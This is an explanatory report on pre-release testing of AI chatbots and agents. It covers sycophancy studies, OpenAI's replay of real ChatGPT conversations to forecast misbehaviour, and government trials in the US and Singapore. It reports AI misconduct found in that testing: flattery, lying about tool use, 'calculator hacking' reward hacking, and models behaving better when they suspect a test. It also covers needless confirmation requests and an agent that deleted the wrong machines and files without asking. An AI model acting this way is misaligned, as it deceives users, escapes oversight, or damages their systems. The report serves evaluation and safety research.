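In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models as of September 2026. Each request stated which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024.

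They also ran a somewhat reassuring experiment in which 1,500 people made economic and social decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, with or without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot's advice favoured participants' initial leanings but still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, most of this effect disappeared, and participants found the chatbot slightly less useful. That seems at odds with HH's success in its A/B test. However, HH differed from other versions in ways besides flattery, and choosing an investment is quite unlike confiding in a chatbot every night.

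Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts a reply as a failure only if it endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needed correction. On 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing, 14 models had failure rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The automated grader matched the majority view of human labellers on 92% of a sample. Such checks matter because *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) warns that many sycophancy scores come from graders that nobody has compared with human judgment. It also cites evidence that scores change considerably when users ask a question instead of asserting something.

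Bhattacharjee and colleagues then gave each model a one-paragraph profile of the user, similar to what a chatbot with memory might have. The failure rate rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. In May 2025 OpenAI had said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect on real users may be larger or smaller. Still, a company that tests for flattery only on accounts with no stored user information is likely to underestimate how much its models flatter users.

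## Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations before release

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a new model on conversations that people have had with ChatGPT. Staff remove the old model's last reply from each conversation and let the new model write a replacement. They can then estimate how often the new model will misbehave without first exposing users to it, as an A/B test would.

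*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts for several GPT-5 models with what happened after release. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll worked on both this paper and the earlier experiments with thumbs-up ratings.

### How the simulation works

1. Staff draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it. The part they keep is the prefix.
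2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Auditing software searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Staff add any important discoveries to their list. They write instructions for a grader, here another language model, to recognise each kind of misbehaviour, and then freeze the instructions.
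5. The grader labels the simulated replies. The share it flags is the forecast, which the people deciding on the release can take into account.
6. If OpenAI releases the model, the same grader labels a sample of real conversations with it, and staff compare the two results.

Freezing the grader's instructions matters because stricter grading after release could make an unchanged model look worse. The random sample matters because testers usually pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, which is a good way to find weaknesses but doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into them.

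The new model writes only one reply in each conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates. Still, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies, the method can show how a new model answers someone who already believes that ChatGPT is revealing the mysteries of the universe, but not whether the new model would have led them to believe it.

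### Predicted and realised rates

The misbehaviour rate here is the share of replies that the grader flags. Williams and colleagues write *r*(X → Y) for the predicted rate, which comes from letting the new model X answer prefixes from the old model Y. The realised rate, *r*(X), comes from real conversations with X after its release. The multiplicative error is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller:

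error = max( *r*(X → Y) / *r*(X), *r*(X) / *r*(X → Y) )

Suppose the grader flags 30 of 200,000 simulated replies, or 15 per 100,000. After release it flags 70 of 700,000 real replies, or 10 per 100,000. The error is 15/10, or 1.5. A forecast of 6.7 per 100,000 would have the same error in the other direction, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. The researchers add half a case to each count and one reply to each sample to avoid dividing by zero when the grader finds no cases.

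The ratio of actual to forecast rates is a suitable measure of error when misbehaviour is rare. If a company expects one case per 100,000 replies and gets ten, the difference is only nine cases per 100,000, but its safety staff will have ten times as many cases to handle as they planned for. However, the ratio is the same for a rise from 1 to 3 per 100,000 as for a rise from 100 to 300, and it doesn't reflect how much harm each case does.

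### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work the model has not done, and one covers evaluation awareness.

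The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This protected the new forecasts from hindsight, but the team made them too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

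Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first uses OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which cover nine of the categories and consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one.

### Where the forecasts succeeded and failed

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among the categories that the Challenging Prompts cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Across all tracked categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

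Part of the gap comes from extremism. No model in the comparison produced extremist content on the Challenging Prompts, so those tests could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall, and they missed all three changes. The simulation got all three right, but the rates were at most 4.6 per 100,000, so a few flagged replies could decide the direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation does seem better, but I would not read much into the exact figure of 92%.

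The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across releases was 1.5. But by my calculation from the published rates for GPT-5.4, simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5. Some of the individual forecasts were much better than that, and some much worse:

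| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of forecast | Error of repeating GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
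| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the last release's rates overall, but the results did not support this. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real counts. If the forecast is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, the score is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, with a *p*-value of 0.66. This score heavily weights common misbehaviour, so the forecast for invented facts worsened the simulation's average more than the forecast for calculator hacking did, even though the relative error on calculator hacking was far larger. Even without calculator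 hacking, the last release's rates would have scored slightly better.

The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the last release's rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is an advantage, because large changes matter most to a company deciding on a release. But nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much. The company has to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large change, and it would have been wrong to believe the one for calculator hacking.

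In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this about a sixth as often as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 did it about three times as often, 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

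Evidence that the simulation predicts exact rates better than the Challenging Prompts is also weak. It came closer in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmation because, after seeing the outcomes, they had corrected a mistake that made the Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. The 6 March forecasts, the only ones available before the release, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

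### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations. Because the prefixes match, any gap between those results and GPT-5.4's real rates must come mainly from the simulation. They also compared those results with the results from GPT-5.2's prefixes to see how much the change in conversations matters.

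Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, and they say they have since fixed this. I find this fairly encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

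Rates also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between releases, though changes to the system prompt and other adjustments caused some of this variation. OpenAI could therefore forecast a model's first two weeks correctly and still be wrong about its third month. The researchers now think it may be better to take prefixes from only the most recent weeks.

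### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has listed

The search for new misbehaviour is meant to catch problems that OpenAI has no test for, as was the case with flattery in April 2025. Williams and colleagues applied it to simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. The search did not need examples of calculator hacking in the old conversations, because the new model's replies contained them.

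The researchers knew of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and this one was common, so finding it is only weak evidence that the search would find others. For GPT-5.4, they found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. They calculate that any new type of misalignment occurring in more than about one in 35,000 replies would very probably have appeared at least ten times. But the calculation assumes that the search never misses a type that appears ten times, which nobody has shown.

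If someone had written a grader for flattery, replaying a few thousand conversations with the old and new versions of GPT-4o would very likely have shown that the update was more flattering, without exposing any users to it. Without such a grader, OpenAI would have had to rely on the search. Flattery is still not one of the 20 categories. The closest are reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance, and the forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three.

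### Evaluation awareness

Another advantage of real conversations is that a model is less likely to recognise them as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with ordinary users. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that this evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using replies from GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each complete conversation was a test or real use. They also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade it.

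| Measure | Conventional tests | Simulation | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.12% |

The detector seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Some of its mistakes about real conversations are understandable, because users test ChatGPT's abilities and ask for help with school assignments.

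These measures do not all show the same thing. A model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about being tested while answering, and GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested far less often than the detector recognised a test. A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing it down. But the figures for simulated and real conversations are so close that the simulation probably removes most of the problem for ordinary chat.

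The evidence is less reassuring for newer models working as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, but it may have behaved better because it suspected a test.

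OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task in which either model's reasoning had shown awareness of being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. The check helps, but it excludes only tasks where a model put its suspicion into words, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the improvement could therefore still be an effect of the test. OpenAI also points out that the original work came from a mix of models, which makes the 0.76% hard to compare.

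### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent tasks are also harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original task. Testing an unreleased model on the live systems would be risky because it could delete data or leak secrets.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, and found that the invented results became much more realistic when the simulator had four kinds of help:

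- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical answer;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, a judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and chose which was real. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the figure was between 42% and 43%, but OpenAI used a newer judge in those tests, so the simulations may not have become worse.

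The method gave a useful warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation, seriously unwanted actions were more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports increases of similar size when employees used the model. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others, killed the processes running on them and deleted files without asking. OpenAI released the model because such cases remained rare, and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks. These results come from OpenAI's staff, whose work may differ a lot from its customers' work.

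### Using public conversations instead of private logs

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but an outside auditor could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to generate the last reply in each.

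The forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than I would have expected from conversations that were two or three years old. An auditor could use such forecasts to notice that one problem is about ten times as common as another, but should not rely on them to detect a 50% rise.

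Auditors usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Without this reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) included more models and found a similarly modest loss of accuracy overall, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because it is hard to tell from a confident answer alone whether the model had doubts.

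WildChat is also of little use for forecasting how agents misbehave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents' work than for the rest. I am unsure how to interpret that figure, because those six are among the eight misalignment categories for which they report an average error of only about 4. They may have calculated the two figures differently. Calculator hacking belongs to this agent-related group, but GPT-5.1 did it in tests using WildChat at a rate similar to the real one.

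An outsider can use the same conversations to compare companies, which the companies cannot do with their private logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and their ranking was nearly identical under both methods.

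Sheahan and Carroll warn that this does not prove ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, because both rankings may mostly reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but an auditor would want to try a judge from another company.

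An outside auditor would probably do somewhat worse than these results suggest. Sheahan and Carroll tested OpenAI's models with the company's full set of production safeguards, while an auditor would normally use the API, which can give different results from the website. The auditor also cannot check a forecast after release, because the real rates come from private conversations. OpenAI has done this check for a few of its models. Unless other companies do the same, nobody can tell whether forecasts from WildChat are as accurate for their models.

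### Rare disasters and conversations outside the sample

A random sample is a poor way to look for very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a one in ten chance of containing a case. ChatGPT has so many users that such a failure could still happen dozens of times a week. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but they have not yet tried it here. Red teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities therefore remain necessary.

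Old conversations also cannot show what people will ask for once a model can do more. If a new version gains the ability to control a user's computer, few earlier users will have asked ChatGPT to do that, so a larger sample would not help much. The good results come from four fairly similar models released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues say these results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

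Many current conversations are missing too. The ChatGPT study left out users who do not allow OpenAI to train on their data, temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive subjects, such as suicidal thoughts, so the mental health rates could be wrong for the users who matter most. A recruitment firm that builds a product on OpenAI's API would learn almost nothing about its own risks from these forecasts.

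Such a firm could run its own simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer for the whole conversation, and other software supplies invented results when the agent uses a tool. Unlike OpenAI's replay, this can show how one bad answer leads to another, but it depends on how convincingly the model imitates a customer. Across four versions of an agent, scores in simulation were highly correlated with scores in real use, though four versions are very few for judging a correlation.

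Nubank uses the simulation to choose which versions to test live, so it does not need exact rates. One agent that the researchers improved this way raised customer satisfaction by 36.69 points in a live trial, on a scale from −100 to 100. Satisfaction has the same weakness here as in OpenAI's A/B test, but the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a human also rose, by 4.9 percentage points.

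Problems that develop over a long conversation, or that depend on a new feature, may appear only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having a reasoning model study how users respond, since annoyance or confusion can indicate that the previous reply was bad. OpenAI's simulation can't use this signal because it stops before the user responds. But users' reactions are a poor way to detect flattery, as the April update showed.

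### Who checks the forecasts

OpenAI chooses the conversations, categories and graders, and publishes only totals. This protects users' privacy, but outsiders have to trust that the sample is fair and that the graders, which make mistakes, work well enough. Registering the forecasts publicly for GPT-5.4 was a good safeguard because it lets readers see that the researchers changed their forecasts after the release, and that correcting one wrongly copied number made the method look worse.

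OpenAI has not always been able to compare its forecasts with the real rates. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation so much that, according to the GPT-5.6 system card, a fair comparison was not possible. OpenAI says it will prioritise making this comparison possible in future. Running the old grader once more alongside the new one would have allowed at least a partial check, provided that the old forecasts covered the same kinds of conversation.

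The GPT-5.6 card also shows that developers must still judge whether a forecast rate is acceptable. OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, an increase from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It decided that the rate was still low enough and released the model. That may have been reasonable, but the card doesn't specify what predicted rate would have stopped the release.

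## Government trials that tested whole applications in the United States and Singapore

OpenAI makes and checks its own forecasts, but in two government programmes outsiders tested finished applications. The American programme gave people invented tasks and published detailed scores. The Singaporean programme worked mostly on products that companies already used, and left the results with those companies.

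### Three ways of testing one application

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement and technical standards, runs a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks, and each task stood in for a more serious risk:

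- In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a series without giving away the plot. This represents protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet. This represents the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it helps plan a trip. This represents the risk that a model confidently states something false.

The substitutes are convenient, but it is unclear how far the results apply to the risks they stand in for. Developers train their models to withhold instructions for making weapons, but probably put much less effort into training them not to reveal the ending of *Friends*.

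NIST tested the applications at three levels. It calls the first level model testing, although it tests the whole application. An engineer typically sends the application a fixed script of prompts. NIST (2025) published the scripts, which contain three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. Most of the Meal Planner prompts ask how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a budget of $50.

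At the second level, red teamers try to make the application violate its guardrails, which specify what it may share and what it must withhold. A TV chatbot violates its guardrails if it reveals a major plot twist, but also if it refuses to say what else the main actors have appeared in, so an application cannot do well by refusing everything.

The third level is field testing, in which people use the application without trying to break it. Each tester first had a free session on any topic. They then got a loose instruction, such as to plan a meal around their own dietary restrictions or preferences, and chatted until they had what they needed. Afterward, they reported in a questionnaire whether the answers were accurate and complete, whether they trusted the application, and whether they would cook the meal.

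OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o recorded how users reacted in their own conversations, but it could not show whether they believed the answers or meant to act on them. Evaluators can ask field testers about both directly, although the testers know they are in a study and no one is relying on the dinners they plan. NIST describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

### Combining the judgments into one score

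*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST scored the applications and gives results for three of them. The data come from 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 sessions that expert annotators labelled. Humans made all the judgments, without model graders.

NIST calls the score the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It runs from 0 to 10, and a higher number means more risk. In the pilot it covers only validity and reliability, which roughly means whether the application does its job properly. The calculation works upwards from individual answers:

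1. Annotators answer set questions about each session, and red teamers and field testers answer questionnaires. NIST converts the answers to the 0–10 scale.
2. It summarises the answers to each question across sessions.
3. It averages the questions, separately for annotators and testers. For the field testers' own answers, it takes the median.
4. It averages the annotators' and testers' results to get a score for each level of testing.
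5. The highest of the three becomes the overall score.

The Meal Planner application shows how this works. For the scripted sessions, the annotators' answers gave it 9.00 for failing to operate as claimed, 7.00 for responses that did not reflect the request, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction. The average is

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

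NIST collected no questionnaires at this level, so 6.30 is also the score for model testing. Red teaming scored 3.39 and field testing 2.80, so the overall score is 6.30.

Taking the highest score stops a good result in one kind of test from hiding a bad result in another. But it also made this application's overall score depend entirely on eight prompts, mostly about hamburgers. An average of the three levels would have been 4.16. With samples this small, the highest score also tends to overstate the risk, because any level that comes out too high by chance can become the overall score.

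NIST's use of the median also affected the scores. On five questions, field testers' answers gave the TV Spoilers application scores of 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, the field-testing score would have dropped from 4.29 to 3.46, below the red-teaming score, and the overall score would have dropped from 4.29 to 3.55. Anyone can check this because NIST published the score for each question, which is an advantage over a benchmark that reports a single number.

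NIST decided which questions would count towards validity and reliability only after the testing. This is a weakness because an evaluator who chooses afterwards may favour the questions that give a neat result, even without meaning to. NIST says it can make this choice in the design phase in future.

### Where the three levels disagreed

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall risk score |
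|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder, on a proprietary model | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers, on an open-source model | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner, on a fine-tuned open-source model | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The levels gave broadly consistent results for Pathfinder, indicating low risk. Annotators found no out-of-date information in the scripted sessions, though they did find some in the other two kinds.

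The TV Spoilers application looked best in the scripted test but worst to its intended users. Field testers gave it middling marks for helpfulness and completeness. They did not think it had revealed spoilers, yet annotators recorded guardrail violations in the field sessions. The two results could be consistent, because a person who has not watched a series may not recognise a spoiler, and the annotators also had to count cases where the chatbot wrongly withheld information.

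Meal Planner showed the opposite pattern, doing poorly on the script while its users were fairly content. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. The script's wording makes the last two explanations plausible. Several prompts begin with phrases like "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense if an application receives each prompt as a new conversation.

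With only 19 field testers, the pilot cannot show how common a fault is. Even if all 19 had used the same application and none had met a particular fault, that fault could still affect about one user in seven. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues across the whole pilot, but the content-quality category received only 65 annotations, compared with 964 for risk. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for low-value information in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. The applications used different models for different tasks, so such similar scores suggest that the question about low-value information reveals little about any one of them.

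Annotators also found it hard to decide whether a guardrail had failed. In one set of annotations, they could not answer that question in 111 of the 741 cases where they reached it. When they gave a clear answer, they found a violation 29% of the time. In a second set, which NIST describes as calibrated, the figure was 18%, though the two sets may not cover the same dialogues.

Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models, because the scores do not yet account for uncertainty. The scores are more useful to a developer looking for specific faults. For example, the developer of the TV chatbot learned that users found its answers incomplete, which the three scripted prompts could hardly have shown.

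### Singapore's pairs of companies and testers

Singapore began its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), brought together companies that had built or deployed generative AI and firms that specialise in testing it. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 deployers and 16 testing firms took part, about half from Singapore and the rest from eight other places. Nine of the 17 applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's staff and five served customers or the public.

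The pilot's rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, not only the model in it. They excluded reviews of company procedures, such as the process audits that Kim and colleagues tried on the housing tool. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

One pair was Changi General Hospital and the consulting company SoftServe. The hospital had adapted a version of Anthropic's Claude to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommend when the patient should have the next examination. It hoped eventually to use the tool without a person checking every summary. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes the test, which used about 100 anonymised historical reports and took around 30 hours.

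The hospital had been checking its summaries with a standard accuracy score. Such scores can give every fact the same weight, although a wrong number of polyps may make the whole summary useless. SoftServe instead tested the facts and the recommendation separately. It compared eight facts the model had extracted, such as the number and size of the polyps, with facts that medical experts had confirmed. It then compared the model's recommendation with the experts', and wrote the medical guideline as a computer program to check whether the recommendation followed from the facts.

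This showed that the model sometimes got a fact wrong but still gave the right recommendation, an error that a test of the final answer would have missed. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so an error may not matter for one patient but matter a great deal for another. The program itself did not cover some unusual cases.

The results are confidential, but the sample size limits how precisely they could measure the tool's accuracy. If the tool had been right on 95 of 100 reports, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. With 1,000 reports, a number the case study mentions for estimating real-world accuracy, the range would shrink to roughly 93% to 96%. Even that might be too wide for a hospital that wants to stop checking every summary.

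In the second pairing, two firms tested AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that PRISM Eval used automated red teaming to map how the chatbot responded in six areas of content safety. Guardrails AI took a less adversarial approach. It invented travellers with different needs, had a language model write large numbers of questions for them, and looked for made-up answers, toxic content and needless refusals. To measure the refusals, the testers counted how many of the requests AskMax turned down were ones it should have answered. Like NIST's two-way guardrails, this prevents a chatbot from looking safe merely because it is unhelpful.

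### What the testers learned

Choosing what to test took up much of the time. Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers examined some of them. Inaccurate answers were the most common concern, but the details depended on the product. A bank worried about breaking the rules on investment advice, while a company that sells a tool for screening job candidates wanted to compare the tool's outcomes by sex and race. Letting deployers name the risks keeps tests relevant, but a deployer can leave out a risk to avoid evidence of a problem.

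Even a measure with a clear name can be defined in more than one way. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness" to a source. One version checks that the source supports everything in the answer, and another checks only that nothing in the answer contradicts the source. If a medical summary says the patient has no allergies but the original report never mentions them, the summary fails the first check and passes the second.

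Thirteen of the 17 pairs in the Singaporean pilot had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most of the applications already had users, but the pilot could not use data from live operation. Some products do not keep detailed enough records, and companies may have to anonymise records before testers can use them. The testers relied instead on historical records, invented cases and attacks, so in this respect the pilot was further from real use than readers might expect from the word "live".

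Invented cases are easy to produce in bulk, but people can still misjudge how many they need. Testers using random, independent prompts would need about 92,000 to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In an article within the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough for that level of confidence, but 10,000 random, independent prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure even once. Testers can improve the odds by concentrating on situations where they expect failures.

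Looking inside the application also helped the testing firm Advai, which attacked Checkmate, a service that checks suspected scams. Advai refined its attacks once it knew how Checkmate passes work from one step to the next. But in four cases, testers lacked detailed records of an application's intermediate steps. A deployer that wants a useful audit later would have to build in such records from the start.

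Most testers used a language model as a grader, usually with human experts to check it. AI Verify Foundation considers model graders necessary for large tests, but recommends careful instructions, comparison with human judgments, and continued monitoring in case the grader stops working without anyone noticing. In another article in the report, Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a grader may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, though PwC had not observed this in its own tests. The hospital's case shows that a simple program can sometimes replace the grader for tasks such as counting polyps, but it would be much harder to write one that judges whether a chatbot has offended someone's religion.

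### What followed in 2026

Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Each test can last up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group included a chatbot that gives children emotional support and another tool from Changi General Hospital, which answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. Both seem riskier than most of the internal tools in the original pilot.

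On 18 May 2026 Singapore also announced a programme to accredit AI testers. Accreditation should help a hospital tell a competent testing firm from a bad one, but it would not by itself make the firm independent of its client. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) advertises the Sandbox to testing firms partly as a way to meet potential customers, and a firm that hopes for repeat business has a reason to soften its criticism.

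IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* gives guidance for testing applications before launch. It covers five risks and discusses how much testing is enough and what score is good enough, questions that each pair in the pilot had to work out for itself.

In the United States, NIST published a manual in September 2026 for organisations that want to plan an ARIA-style evaluation. In August, NIST (2026) had asked for comments on a draft of TEVV-Athlon, a broader evaluation framework.

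### Who set the criteria and who saw the results

| | ARIA pilot | Singapore pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | NIST, with common tasks and guardrails | Each deployer, often with its tester's help |
| Who saw the test results | NIST, which published scores for three unnamed applications | The deployer and the tester |
| Public link to earlier tests of the model | None; the published scores do not name the models | None; a case study may name the model but gives no scores |

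NIST's approach is better for outsiders, who can examine the questions and recalculate the scores, but it is less useful to a hospital, because no common set of tasks would include the guideline on colonoscopies. Singapore's approach finds faults that matter to a particular deployer, but the public learns only how a test worked, not whether the product passed. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did not ask for the results either, so the government could not compare products or notice the same fault in several of them. Confidentiality probably persuaded some companies to take part.

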